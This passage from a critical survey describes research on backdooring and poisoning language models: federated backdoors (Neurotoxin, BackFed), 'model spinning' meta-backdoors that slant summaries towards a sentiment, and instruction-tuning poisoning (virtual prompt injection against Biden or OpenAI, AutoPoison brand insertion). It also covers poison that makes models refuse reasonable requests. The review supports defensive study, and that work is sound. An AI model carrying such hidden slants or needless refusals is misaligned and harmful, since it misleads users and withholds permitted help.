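Shejwalkar and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker could control only a very small share of the devices in a deployed system, and that simple defences like clipping prevent most attacks when the share is that small.

Sun and colleagues had already suggested that a realistic system has ten million phones or more, of which the server picks 100 to 1,000 per round. If the attacker needs to control a certain share of the phones, the shares used in experiments would mean a large number of phones in a system of this size.

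| Experiment | Share of participants controlled | Phones out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, next word, 50% average success | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Yoo and Kwak, film reviews | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, edge cases | 0.5% to 1% | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Yoo and Kwak, text generation | 3% to 5% | 300,000 to 500,000 |

The 1,000 phones in the top row would be enough only if the server accepts updates of any length. If the server clips updates and picks 1,000 participants per round, these phones would supply one update every ten rounds on average, and each update would have a thousandth of the weight in its round's average. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that alters the software on its employees' work phones in order to smear a competitor. Few companies have 50,000 employees with work phones, and the scheme would have to stay secret.

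Zhang and colleagues reply that the sceptics mainly studied untargeted attacks, which try to make a model worse at everything. A backdoor changes far less and is harder to notice. The distinction is fair, so evidence that clipping stops untargeted attacks does not show that it stops backdoors. But the number of phones an attacker controls limits both kinds of attack, and the Neurotoxin experiments avoid this limit by choosing when the attacker takes part.

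In the weakest attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attacker sends 40 of as many as 22,000 updates, which they describe as poisoning about 0.2% of the system. But those 40 updates arrive in consecutive rounds, and each has a tenth of the weight in its round. An attacker who controlled 0.2% of the 8,000 simulated devices would have 16 of them, and a server that picks ten devices at random each round would choose one of the 16 about every 50 rounds. In the noise test above, an ordinary backdoor had faded after 17 rounds, even though the attacker had spent 40 rounds planting it. A Neurotoxin backdoor might last through gaps of 50 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who has to build one up with gaps that long between updates.

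### The same attacks under the same conditions

The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) tested many attacks and defences in the same simulated systems. Attackers took part only when randomly selected, and each had different data. The benchmark assumed that attackers control 10% of the participants, which is generous to them.

*BackFed* tested next-word prediction on the 83,293 Reddit users from the 2018 experiment, with a similar small model. The trigger was again about pasta from Astoria, but ended in "tastes". After 200 rounds of model replacement, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and it still did 200 rounds after the attackers had left. But the attackers made up 10% of the users, which is about 8,300 people here and would be a million phones in a system of ten million. Of the three triggers that Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared, the one ending in "tastes" had also needed the smallest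 change to the model. The result confirms that the attack works when attackers have a great deal of access, but it doesn't address the sceptics' objection.

The first version of *BackFed* does not name a defence for this test. It compares defences only on images, so it does not show how well clipping or the median protects a next-word model. The image results still help explain why earlier papers disagreed about clipping. The table shows attack success on a standard set of small photographs when attackers plant a fixed patch of pixels. *Trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest submitted values for each weight and averages the rest.

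| How the server combines updates | Attackers scale up their updates in one round | Attackers take part repeatedly, without scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Clipping removed the one-round attack completely, as Sun and colleagues would have expected, but did little against attackers who repeatedly sent updates of normal size. The median and the trimmed mean did no better than a plain average against these repeated attacks. Krum worked well against them but failed against scaled updates, because those resembled one another and so looked like a consensus. None of the five rules did well against both kinds of attack. In tests without an attacker, clipping lowered image accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 74.8% to 73.3%, while the median lowered it to 54.1%.

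These comparisons assume that the server can read every update, which secure aggregation prevents. Clipping could in principle still work with range proofs, but Krum and the median need to compare participants' individual updates.

*BackFed* also reports that Neurotoxin's advantage on images depended on whether the attackers shared one set of poisoned data. When they used different data, their updates pointed in different directions and changed more of the weights that honest participants use. Neurotoxin's experiments had also used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it, which can make an attack look more reliable than it is. In its revised 2026 version, *BackFed* reports that bugs in the published code of several attacks had inflated their results. Most of the attacks also required so much extra computation that a server with a time limit would reject their updates as late.

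### Federated fine-tuning of large language models

An attacker can make up a larger share of the participants when they are organisations rather than phones. Suppose ten hospitals fine-tune a shared chatbot, each on its own private instructions and answers. One dishonest hospital is 10% of the participants and takes part in every round, much like the attackers in the Neurotoxin experiments. The hospitals know who the others are, which may deter an attacker, but if they use secure aggregation, nobody can tell whose update carried the backdoor.

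The poison may also arrive without a dishonest participant. Organisations often collect instruction data from public sources, so several honest participants could hold poisoned examples, and one could hold mostly poisoned ones. Defences such as Krum work by finding the participant who differs from the rest, so they don't help if the poison is spread among all of them. Because the server can't inspect the data, each participant would have to search its own examples, and one whose data was mostly poisoned might mistake the poison for normal data unless the participants compared findings. Research on this setting is recent, such as *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Haodong Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

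Yoo and Kwak found that 3% to 5% of participants could make a text-generation model produce a chosen sequence of words whenever the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues planted their insults in a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 as well as in the smaller next-word model. Both studies date from 2022, and neither shows how many participants it would take to plant a backdoor in a current chatbot, which starts with far more pre-training and may have thousands of times as many parameters.

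### Sentiment in name only

No federated study appears to have used a backdoor to change the sentiment or stance of generated text. Several have a "sentiment" task, but these are fixed-output attacks on classifiers, in which the attacker chooses the label in advance. Wang and colleagues made a classifier label tweets praising Lanthimos as negative, Zhang and colleagues did the same with reviews that mention a 3D film, and *BackFed* used a trigger sentence that made the label positive.

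The insults in the Neurotoxin experiments come closer. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to complete several phrases of the same form, such as "Roads in Portugal are", with hostile words from a short list. The output expresses an attitude, but it varies only within the list and doesn't depend on the rest of the message.

A slant that appears in many contexts, such as praise for a politician, would probably be harder to keep in a federated model. The methods that make backdoors last put them in rare sentences, rarely changed weights or the embeddings of unused tokens. A broad slant would have to use many of the weights the model uses for ordinary writing, and honest participants would keep retraining those.

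## Model spinning: outputs slanted by sentiment instead of fixed in advance

In federated learning, honest participants would keep retraining the weights that hold a broad slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided this problem in 2021 by assuming that the attacker runs the training. They trained summarisation, translation and text-generation models to lean towards a chosen sentiment whenever the input contains a chosen word, such as the name of a company or politician, and called this *model spinning*.

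The largest model they attacked had 406 million parameters, so their success rates describe an earlier generation of models. Their method of measuring slant, using one model to score another's output, is still common.

### Why the attacker can't write the answers in advance

Spinning works only on tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as summarisation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say it is impossible in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, because each sentence has one correct tagging.

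The attacker can't easily supply training examples, because writing a favourable summary of every article about a politician is the job the attacker wants the model to do. There may also be few articles about a new politician.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore describe the attacker's goal as a test on the output instead of a text to copy:

$$t^{*}_{meta}: \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs, and the test returns 1 if an output serves the attacker. For a fixed-output attack the test is trivial, for instance checking whether the translation contains "illegal immigrants". To test for a slant, the attacker needs a second model, such as a sentiment classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the second model's task the *meta-task* and this kind of backdoor a *meta-backdoor*.

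Attackers no longer face this shortage of examples, because language models can write them. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite existing summaries with the opposite sentiment, then poisoned three summarisers with the results. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about a public figure, and fine-tuning on these made four open models give negative answers about that person. Ordinary data poisoning can now slant a model's outputs, which looked impractical in 2021.

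### Pseudo-words

Gradient descent can't directly adjust the summariser's weights to raise the score the classifier gives its written summaries. The method depends on how the score responds to a tiny change in a weight, and such a change usually leaves every chosen word, and therefore the score, the same.

Suppose the summariser gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "steady", 0.3 for "grim" and 0.1 for "great". For simplicity, suppose also that the classifier's embedding of each word is one number instead of hundreds, with 0 for "steady", −2 for "grim" and 2 for "great". If the summariser always picks the most likely word, the classifier receives 0, the embedding of "steady". If training moves 0.1 of the probability from "grim" to "great", the classifier still receives 0, so its score does not show that the change helped.

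Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skip the picking. They feed the classifier the average of all the embeddings, weighted by probability, which they call a *pseudo-word*. In the example, the pseudo-word is

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 2 = -0.4$$

before the change and 0 after it. The score now responds to small changes, so training can follow it. In general, if $\theta$ is the summariser, $\sigma$ the function that turns its raw scores into probabilities, and $W^{\phi}_{emb}$ the embedding table of the classifier $\phi$, the classifier computes

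$$\phi\big(\sigma(\theta(x)) \times W^{\phi}_{emb}\big)$$

The classifier's own weights stay fixed, and only the summariser changes.

The researchers had to prevent two shortcuts in training. Short outputs end in filler tokens that readers never see, and the summariser could have scored better with the classifier by turning the filler into positive words, so the researchers made the classifier ignore those positions. The training articles also had to contain the trigger, usually the word "Bolshevik". A program looked for a name that appeared in both an article and its summary and replaced it with the trigger in both places. When the researchers put the trigger only in the article, the model learned never to mention it in the summary, which would not help an attacker who wants to promote a name.

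### Four losses

The attacker trains on every article twice, once as it stands ($x$) and once with the trigger ($x^*$). The total loss is

$$\ell = \alpha L_t^{x,y} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{meta}^{x^*,z} + \frac{1}{c}\left(\alpha L_t^{x^*,\tilde{y}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{meta}^{x,\bar{z}}\right)$$

The first term, $L_t^{x,y}$, is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model's output gets closer to the human summary $y$ of an article without the trigger. The second, $L_{meta}^{x^*,z}$, falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the attacker's chosen label $z$, such as "positive", for the summary of an article with the trigger.

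The third term, $L_t^{x^*,\tilde{y}}$, keeps the summary of a triggered article close to $\tilde{y}$, the original human summary with the trigger's name inserted. That summary has no added slant, so the second and third terms conflict on the same article. The trained model writes a summary that is more positive than the human one but still recognisably about the same events.

The fourth term, $L_{meta}^{x,\bar{z}}$, trains the model towards the opposite label $\bar{z}$, here "negative", on articles without the trigger, to stop the slant from spreading to them.

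The number $\alpha$ divides the weight between the model's normal task and the slant, and $c$ shrinks the last two terms. For the text generator, $\alpha$ was 0.9 and $c$ was 4, so the four weights were 0.9, 0.1, 0.225 and 0.025. For summaries, an algorithm chose $\alpha$ during training. The table shows how changing $c$ affected a summariser trained on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The clean model scored 41.7 on ROUGE-1, and the classifier labelled 41.2% of its summaries positive.

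| $c$ | ROUGE-1, no trigger | ROUGE-1, trigger | Positive, no trigger | Positive, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 21.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 32.8% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 41.0% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 40.9% | 58.6% |
| Infinite (last two terms removed) | 41.5 | 1.8 | 40.8% | 99.5% |

In the bottom row, almost all the triggered summaries score high on the classifier but share almost no words with the human-written ones. Any normal English summary would share words like "the" and "in", so the output must have been close to nonsense. The third term is therefore needed to preserve context, and a high classifier score does not show that a summary is readable.

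With $c$ at 1, the fourth term is so strong that summaries without the trigger become much more negative than the clean model's. Summaries of articles that mention the attacker's favoured name, which is the trigger, have roughly the same tone as the clean model's. The 21-point gap between triggered and untriggered summaries therefore comes mostly from the untriggered ones becoming more negative.

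The headline result of 65.3% comes from the best row. The rates at 8 and 16 are 7 to 10 points lower and don't follow a smooth trend, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

### How far the tone moved

The next table gives the main results. The percentages are shares of outputs that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Task and slant | Clean model | Spun model with trigger | Quality, clean → spun with trigger |
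|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 |
| Summaries, negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 41.2 |
| Summaries, toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.3 |
| Summaries, insulting | 8.4% | 21.4% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 38.0 |
| Continuing a news text (GPT-2), positive | 48.3% | 94.4% | Perplexity 26.3 → 29.4 |
| German–English translation, sentiment | 31.2% | 53.6% | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 |
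| Russian–English translation, sentiment | 34.5% | 48.1% | BLEU 29.7 → 25.2 |

When the attack was meant to make summaries positive, about a third of the triggered summaries were still negative. Of the summaries that would have been negative without the attack, at least 41% no longer were. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the failures to articles too grim for a cheerful summary and to the trigger's position. The attack works better with the trigger in some positions than in others, and the attacker can't choose where a journalist puts a name.

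The raw gain was larger for the positive slant (24.1 points) than for the negative one (14.8), but news is mostly negative, so negative spin had fewer summaries left to turn. It converted at least 36% of those, so the two directions were about equally easy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in their first paper on the attack, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, had expected positive spin to be harder because most news is negative. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found a clearer difference in more recent models. Over more than 1,000 evaluations, backdoors set off by a topic were generally better at producing negative bias, and every kind of backdoor they tried had difficulty producing positive bias.

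Mismatched vocabularies may explain part of the drop in translation quality. The classifier's vocabulary included only 23,283 of the German–English translator's 58,101 tokens, and the researchers say this small overlap causes content to be lost.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried a summariser almost three times the size, with 406 million parameters. Its positive rate rose by 19.8 points, against 24.6 for the smaller model in the same comparison, and it lost more ROUGE-1 (2.2 points against 1.5). They nevertheless conjecture that even bigger models would give better results. The larger model wrote better summaries with or without the attack, but these two runs don't suggest that size makes a model easier to spin.

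### Names that work and datasets that don't

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on summaries with fifteen triggers, including common words, rare words, pairs of words and invented names such as "Marsha Mellow".

Seven triggers, among them "United Nations" and "David Attenborough", raised the positive rate by 8 to 11 points and lowered ROUGE-1 by less than one point. Seven others raised the positive rate by 27 to 30 points and lowered ROUGE-1 by at least two. One trigger fell in between. Name frequency doesn't explain the split, since the second group includes both "Mozilla", which is rare in the data, and "Twitter", which is common. The ROUGE losses suggest that each training run reached a different balance between faithful and positive summaries. An attacker targeting a particular politician couldn't count on the larger increase. Similar names may also be affected, since "Facebook"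 stood out in the researchers' detection test on a model they had spun for "Twitter".

Results on four other collections of text varied even more.

| Dataset | Positive, clean model | Positive, spun model, no trigger | Positive, spun model, trigger | ROUGE-1, clean → spun with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 42.2 → 40.8 |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 48.0 → 46.5 |
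| BIGPATENT (patents) | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | 40.1 → 39.9 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 38.6 → 35.0 |

The researchers call these results similar to those on XSum, but that is hard to accept for Newsroom. The attack gained 2.5 points there and lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.6 points, a larger drop than positive spin had caused on XSum. With 10,000 test articles, a gain of 2.5 points is probably not sampling error, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it. The paper doesn't explain why the attack did so badly on this dataset.

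Summaries of patents are nearly always positive, and the trigger raised the positive rate by only 8.1 points. On patents without the trigger, the spun model's positive rate fell by 39.3 points. The likely cause is the fourth loss term, which trains the model to be negative wherever the trigger is missing and has a larger effect when the normal text is positive. GPT-2's positive rate on text without the trigger fell less, from 48.3% to 34.8%.

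The paper's measure of clean performance would not reveal the problem, since ROUGE-1 on patents without the trigger was 39.4, against 40.1 for the clean model. A patent office using the summariser might still notice that its summaries had become negative about everything except one company. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report that ROUGE has the same weakness when the poison has no trigger. A small share of manipulated summaries in the fine-tuning data can shift sentiment, toxicity or factual accuracy while barely changing ROUGE. The poisoned summarisers also tended to copy sentences from the source instead of composing their own, so Thota and Nilizadeh conclude that a good ROUGE score doesn't prove that a repaired model is sound.

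### Passing the slant on to another model

The attacker may not be able to give the victim a finished summariser, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways a slant might reach a model that the victim trains.

In the first, the attacker uses a spun model to write the missing examples. The model summarises articles with the trigger inserted, and a filter keeps the summaries that are both positive and reasonably close to the human ones. Of 204,045 summaries, 79,960 passed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added these to the original training set and trained a clean model on the mixture, which raised the positive rate on triggered articles by 12.5 points. This is ordinary data poisoning, but the poison made up about 28% of the victim's data, while Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't test smaller amounts, so the result doesn't show how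 much poison is needed to slant a model's outputs.

In the second scenario, the attacker spins a general pre-trained model using news text from a different collection, and the victim fine-tunes it to summarise. A slant of 6.4 points remained, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6. In the third, the victim takes a summariser that the attacker has spun and fine-tunes it on clean articles. A slant of 3.6 points remained.

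Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that all three routes transfer the spin "to some extent". The third route produced about four more positive summaries per hundred triggered articles, compared with 24 more for the original attack. In their first paper, published a few months earlier, they presented nearly the same result as a way to remove the attack. After 50,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the positive rate had dropped to 45%, close to the clean model's 41%. Setting a random tenth of the model's attention weights to zero beforehand gave the same 45% after only 5,000 steps. The first paper's interpretation is better, because most of the slant was gone.

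The slant also weakened when the attacker trained for longer. After 300,000 steps instead of the usual 200,000, triggered summaries came closer to the human ones and the positive rate fell to 49%. The third loss term would be expected to have this effect, since it rewards fidelity to an unslanted summary.

### "Fantastic" and other favourite words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that their method, unlike attacks that insert fixed positive words, shifts the model's whole range of word choices. Their printed samples from GPT-2 give a different impression, because the word "fantastic" appears seven times in two short passages. In a passage about the killing of a lion, it describes protection measures and an opportunity to inform people. In one about a Scottish region, it describes food twice, jobs once and the people once.

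The attacker didn't choose "fantastic", and it appears in several grammatical roles, unlike "dopey", which Wang and colleagues' translator attached to Einstein's name. But it has little to do with the events in the passage, and a reader would notice it as easily as a planted insult. The attack's training produced a word that the sentiment classifier rates highly, possibly because the classifier was trained on Yelp reviews, where "fantastic food" is a natural phrase. The 94.4% success rate for GPT-2 therefore probably includes a lot of repetition. The paper prints no passage from the clean GPT-2, so we can't tell how much of the incoherence was there before the attack.

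The small rise in perplexity isn't evidence against this, because the researchers measured perplexity on real news articles, not on text the model generated.

The translations look similar. In one translation from Russian, about rangers looking for an escaped lion, the lion is "disgraced". In another, a group of old mining waste heaps is "degraded". The human summaries behind these translations contain neither word. The result resembles "illegal immigrants" in Xu and colleagues' experiment, except that the adjective varies with the noun.

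The summaries are slanted in different ways. The positive summary of the lion story is ordinary except for the word "badass" before "lion". The negative summary of the same story uses a true fact from the article for its effect, mentioning that a lion had attacked a woman a week earlier. The positive summary of an article about an election in West Lothian reports a strong sense of optimism "on the banks of the River Clyde", a river the article never mentions. That summary's ROUGE-1 score was 37.3, higher than the clean model's 32.1.

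These samples support part of the claim. The summariser could slant a whole sentence in a way that fit the article, which the fixed-output attacks on translators never did. It also inserted stray adjectives and false details, and the first paper reports that some summaries were strings of positive words with no connection to the article. There are no figures for how often each of these happened.

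### Whether "success" is a stance

According to the paper's abstract, the attack produces outputs that support a "sentiment or point of view". The closest test of a point of view used *entailment*, in which a classifier decides whether a text implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the summariser so that its summaries of articles containing the trigger would imply the hypothesis "success" in one experiment and "disaster" in another.

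The share of summaries that implied "success" rose from 14.6% to 43.4%, and the share that implied "disaster" rose from 9.3% to 47.6%, the largest increase in any summarisation test. ROUGE-1 fell by 2.9 and 3.9 points respectively. The attack also slightly lowered scores on articles without the trigger, which the sentiment attacks had not done.

A stance is a position for or against something, and neither hypothesis specifies what has succeeded or failed. The printed summaries call the lion's escape a "success story" for the lion and turn an article about candidates campaigning for a seat into a report of a Labour victory that the article doesn't contain. In one of the "disaster" summaries, voters elect a wrecking ball. The model added a theme, partly by using the hypothesis word itself, but didn't take a side on any question in the articles. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of printers,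 a poisoned model recommended HP over Epson and gave reasons, which is closer to a stance even though the attack had no trigger.

The method could probably take a full sentence as its hypothesis, such as a claim that a certain minister has been good for the economy, but the researchers didn't try one. Their first paper lists stance as future work.

The tests of the sentiment attacks have a related gap, because the classifier scores the whole output without information about which person or company the attacker cares about. If the trigger were a minister's name and the summary said that delighted crowds cheered as the minister resigned, the classifier would probably label it positive and the attack would count as a success, even though the summary reflects badly on the minister. In the printed examples, the favourable words describe a lion and a town, and none of the outputs contains the trigger.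 The experiments therefore show that mentioning a name can change the tone of a text, but not that the text becomes more favourable to the person named.

### One classifier as both trainer and judge

The percentages are hard to interpret because they come from the same classifier used to train the attack. A model trained against a classifier tends to learn the classifier's peculiarities as well as the quality it is supposed to measure. An extreme case is the output that shared almost no words with the human summaries but scored 99.5% positive.

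In the GPT-2 experiment, the measured sentiment depended heavily on which classifier scored the text. Two classifiers, both trained on Yelp reviews, labelled 48.3% and 39.6% of the clean model's text positive, a difference of almost nine points before any attack. Each spun model then appears to have been scored by the same classifier that was used to train it, reaching 94.4% and 97.1%. The paper doesn't report scoring each spun model with the other classifier, which would have been a simple check.

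The sentiment classifier also seems to have had no neutral label, since the clean summariser's 41.2% positive and 58.8% negative add up to 100%. Even a plain report that rangers are looking for a lion would have counted as positive or negative. Some of the 24-point gain may therefore come from summaries whose sentiment moved only slightly across the midpoint, and few readers would call those slanted.

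In 2025, Min and colleagues avoided one part of this problem by having GPT-4o-mini, whose gradients had not been used to train the models under test, rate answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers from the most affected model averaged about 2.0 on questions about the targeted public figure and 3.8 on unrelated questions. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the poisoned data, so it was rating imitations of its own hostile prose. Unrelated questions are also a weak baseline, because a clean model might already have been less favorable to that figure than to other subjects.

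Nobody has tested the spun outputs on readers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that studies are still needed of whether people believe such text or change their minds because of it, and that these would have to control for the participants, the topic and the setting in which people see the text. They argue that propaganda can work without being true or grammatical, since people share links to articles they haven't opened. But they also call preserving context and appealing to emotion key to successful propaganda. By that standard the repeated "fantastic" would fail, although the classifier counted it as a success.

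## Steering sentiment and stance in instruction-tuned models

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack required the attacker to run the training. By 2023, chatbots could generate hundreds of slanted texts, and an attacker only needed to get some of them into someone else's training data.

The data are for *instruction tuning*, in which a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on requests paired with good replies. Around 50,000 pairs can turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. The 2023 models and their success rates are long out of date, but later studies still use the attack's design.

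### Tone, position and claim

An attacker who wants a model to favour something could slant its *sentiment*, slant its *stance* or plant a *false belief*. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a city's plan to raise bus fares. Slanted sentiment would make the reply describe the plan in cheerful or gloomy words, and a slanted stance would make it support or oppose the plan. A false belief would make it assert something untrue, for instance that fares have not risen in twenty years when they rose last spring.

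A reply's tone, stance and factual accuracy can vary independently. A gloomy reply may conclude that a city has no choice but to raise fares, and a neutral reply may rest on an invented fact. This complicates measurement. Two of the studies below use abortion as a test topic, and a reply that bitterly condemns abortion bans is negative in tone but favourable to abortion rights. Whether it counts as "negative" depends on what the researchers told the judge to look for.

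### A hidden instruction about one politician

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe an attacker who chooses a topic, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as to describe him negatively. The poisoned model should answer questions on that topic as if the user had added the instruction, and answer everything else normally:

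$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $X_t$ is the set of requests on the topic, $p$ is the instruction and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The instruction is "virtual" because nobody types it. Like "Apple iPhone" in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the trigger is natural, but it is a whole subject instead of a phrase. The attacker defines $X_t$ by describing it because nobody could list every question about Biden.

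To create the poisoned data, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions on the topic and had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer them with the instruction attached. They then removed the instruction and kept the questions and answers, so the victim model had to learn the rule from those pairs alone. The victim was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples.

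The researchers tested each topic with 200 new questions, and ChatGPT labelled each answer's sentiment towards the topic as positive, neutral or negative. Measuring sentiment towards the topic fixes one weakness of the spinning experiments, where the classifier scored the whole output no matter whom it was about. The table gives the share of answers with the attacker's chosen sentiment when 520 of the 52,000 training examples (1%) were poisoned. "Told openly" means the researchers put the instruction in the request.

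| Topic and direction | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told openly | Poisoned Alpaca | text-davinci-003, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
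| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Poisoning Alpaca worked better than explicitly instructing a clean Alpaca to be biased, because Alpaca was not very good at following such an instruction. The poisoned model gave biased answers almost as often as text-davinci-003 did when explicitly instructed to. Because text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers, its rate is probably about the highest that a model trained to imitate it could reach.

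The attack raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40% with 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, and to 26% with half as many. Poisoning more than 1% of the data did not raise it further. Yan and colleagues attribute this limit to the questions, because some ask for a plain fact or for Biden's main achievements, and a negative answer to those would be a bad one.

They think OpenAI was the easiest target because it was a fairly new name in 2023, while Alpaca's pre-training text contained long arguments about abortion. Similarly, correct translations of "immigrant" in the training data had helped protect Xu and colleagues' translators from poisoning. But with only three topics, this explanation is a guess. Abortion is also the only one of the three that is an issue with two well-known sides, and a model may have learned to present both.

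GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers to unrelated requests 5.0 out of 10, against 5.1 for clean Alpaca, but on questions about Biden the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The rating for text-davinci-003 dropped by about as much when it was explicitly given the biasing instruction, so the slant itself seems to lower the score. The researchers found the bias hard to spot when reading the answers without checking facts. The poisoning had little effect on answers about comparable topics.

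### A slant against a fixed line of code

Yan and colleagues also used the same kind of poison in a fixed-output attack on the same model. They aimed to make every Python program it wrote include one harmless line that prints a set word. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the line appeared in 39.6% of test programs.

The fixed line began to appear only at a poisoning budget of 0.5%, or about 260 examples, while 26 had been enough to shift the tone of answers about Biden. Souly and colleagues had left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data than trivial ones. Here the behaviour with a simple, exact target needed more.

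Yan and colleagues suggest several reasons. The line is unrelated to the surrounding program, and the poisoned examples placed it in a different spot each time, so the model had no consistent pattern to learn. The test also asked the model to complete half-written functions, whereas the poisoned examples showed it writing programs from a description. Changing the test might narrow the gap. A model with 13 billion parameters was about as easy to turn against Biden as the smaller one, but it learned the line less well. Yan and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at ignoring noise in their training data.

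The comparison is still one of the few that test a slant and a fixed string with the same model, poisoning budget and method. It suggests that attackers can benefit when the output has to fit the context. The model saw many disparaging answers about politicians in pre-training but few stray print statements.

### Filtering out answers that don't fit

Yan and colleagues removed the instruction requesting bias from their poisoned examples to hide their purpose, but the answers still showed a bias that the questions had not asked for. A defender can look for this mismatch. As a defense, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded those below a threshold, a procedure other researchers had designed for cleaning ordinary data.

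In most settings the filter removed the majority of the poison. The rate of negative answers about Biden and OpenAI returned to roughly that of a clean model. The filter was less effective against positive bias towards Biden and against bias in either direction on abortion, but still reduced both.

Reminding the model in each request to answer accurately and without bias barely changed the sentiment of poisoned Alpaca's answers. The reminder had more effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It cut that model's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but the clean model's rate was 0.5%.

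### A brand name where none belongs

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes AutoPoison, a similar attack that needs no trigger. The attacker has GPT-3.5 Turbo answer ordinary questions while working "McDonald's" into each answer, then pairs those answers with the original questions. The researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of a 52,000-example training set this way and used the set to train three sizes of OPT, an open model family from Meta. They counted how many answers to about 15,000 test questions mentioned the brand.

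Mentions of the planted content rose with the amount of poisoned data, and larger OPT models learned the behavior more readily than smaller ones. The newer Llama 2 was less affected than OPT or the first Llama at poisoning budgets of 5% or less. An invented brand worked best of the four things the researchers tried to plant, which included a web link and a little-known restaurant. This fits Yan and colleagues' idea that a name is easy to redefine when little has been written about it.

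Counting how often a poisoned model mentions a brand does not measure whether the model favours it. When asked for an unpopular opinion, one poisoned model said that McDonald's is a terrible fast-food chain, and this counted as a success. A list of famous Swedish companies with McDonald's at the top also counted, although McDonald's is not Swedish. The attacker chooses the word but not the sentence around it, so the attack falls between forcing a fixed output and steering the model's stance.

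For comparison, the researchers made cruder poison by inserting a phrase with the brand name into clean answers at random, and it had less effect. As with Yan's print statement, models learned text more easily when it fitted its surroundings.

A second version of the attack taught models to refuse reasonable requests. One poisoned model declined to name the largest US state, saying it had no access to real-time information. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each refusal gave a reason. When the poisoned examples all used one stock refusal, the models gave fewer refusals with reasons as the poisoning budget grew, while the varied refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo carried over to new questions. An attacker could use this to make a competitor's product seem useless, but the refusals don't express a stance on any topic.

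Yan and colleagues compared their method with AutoPoison and found that 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative with their method, against 10.5% with AutoPoison. The test was hardly fair to AutoPoison, which poisons random questions, few of which would have been about Biden.

### Whether praise is harder to plant than blame

Work in 2023 considered an outside attacker with a few dozen poisoned examples. Das and colleagues assumed in 2026 that the attacker builds and publishes the model, and can therefore poison any share of the fine-tuning data. They tested shares of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which was then almost three years old. They took their topics and test questions from Yan and colleagues.

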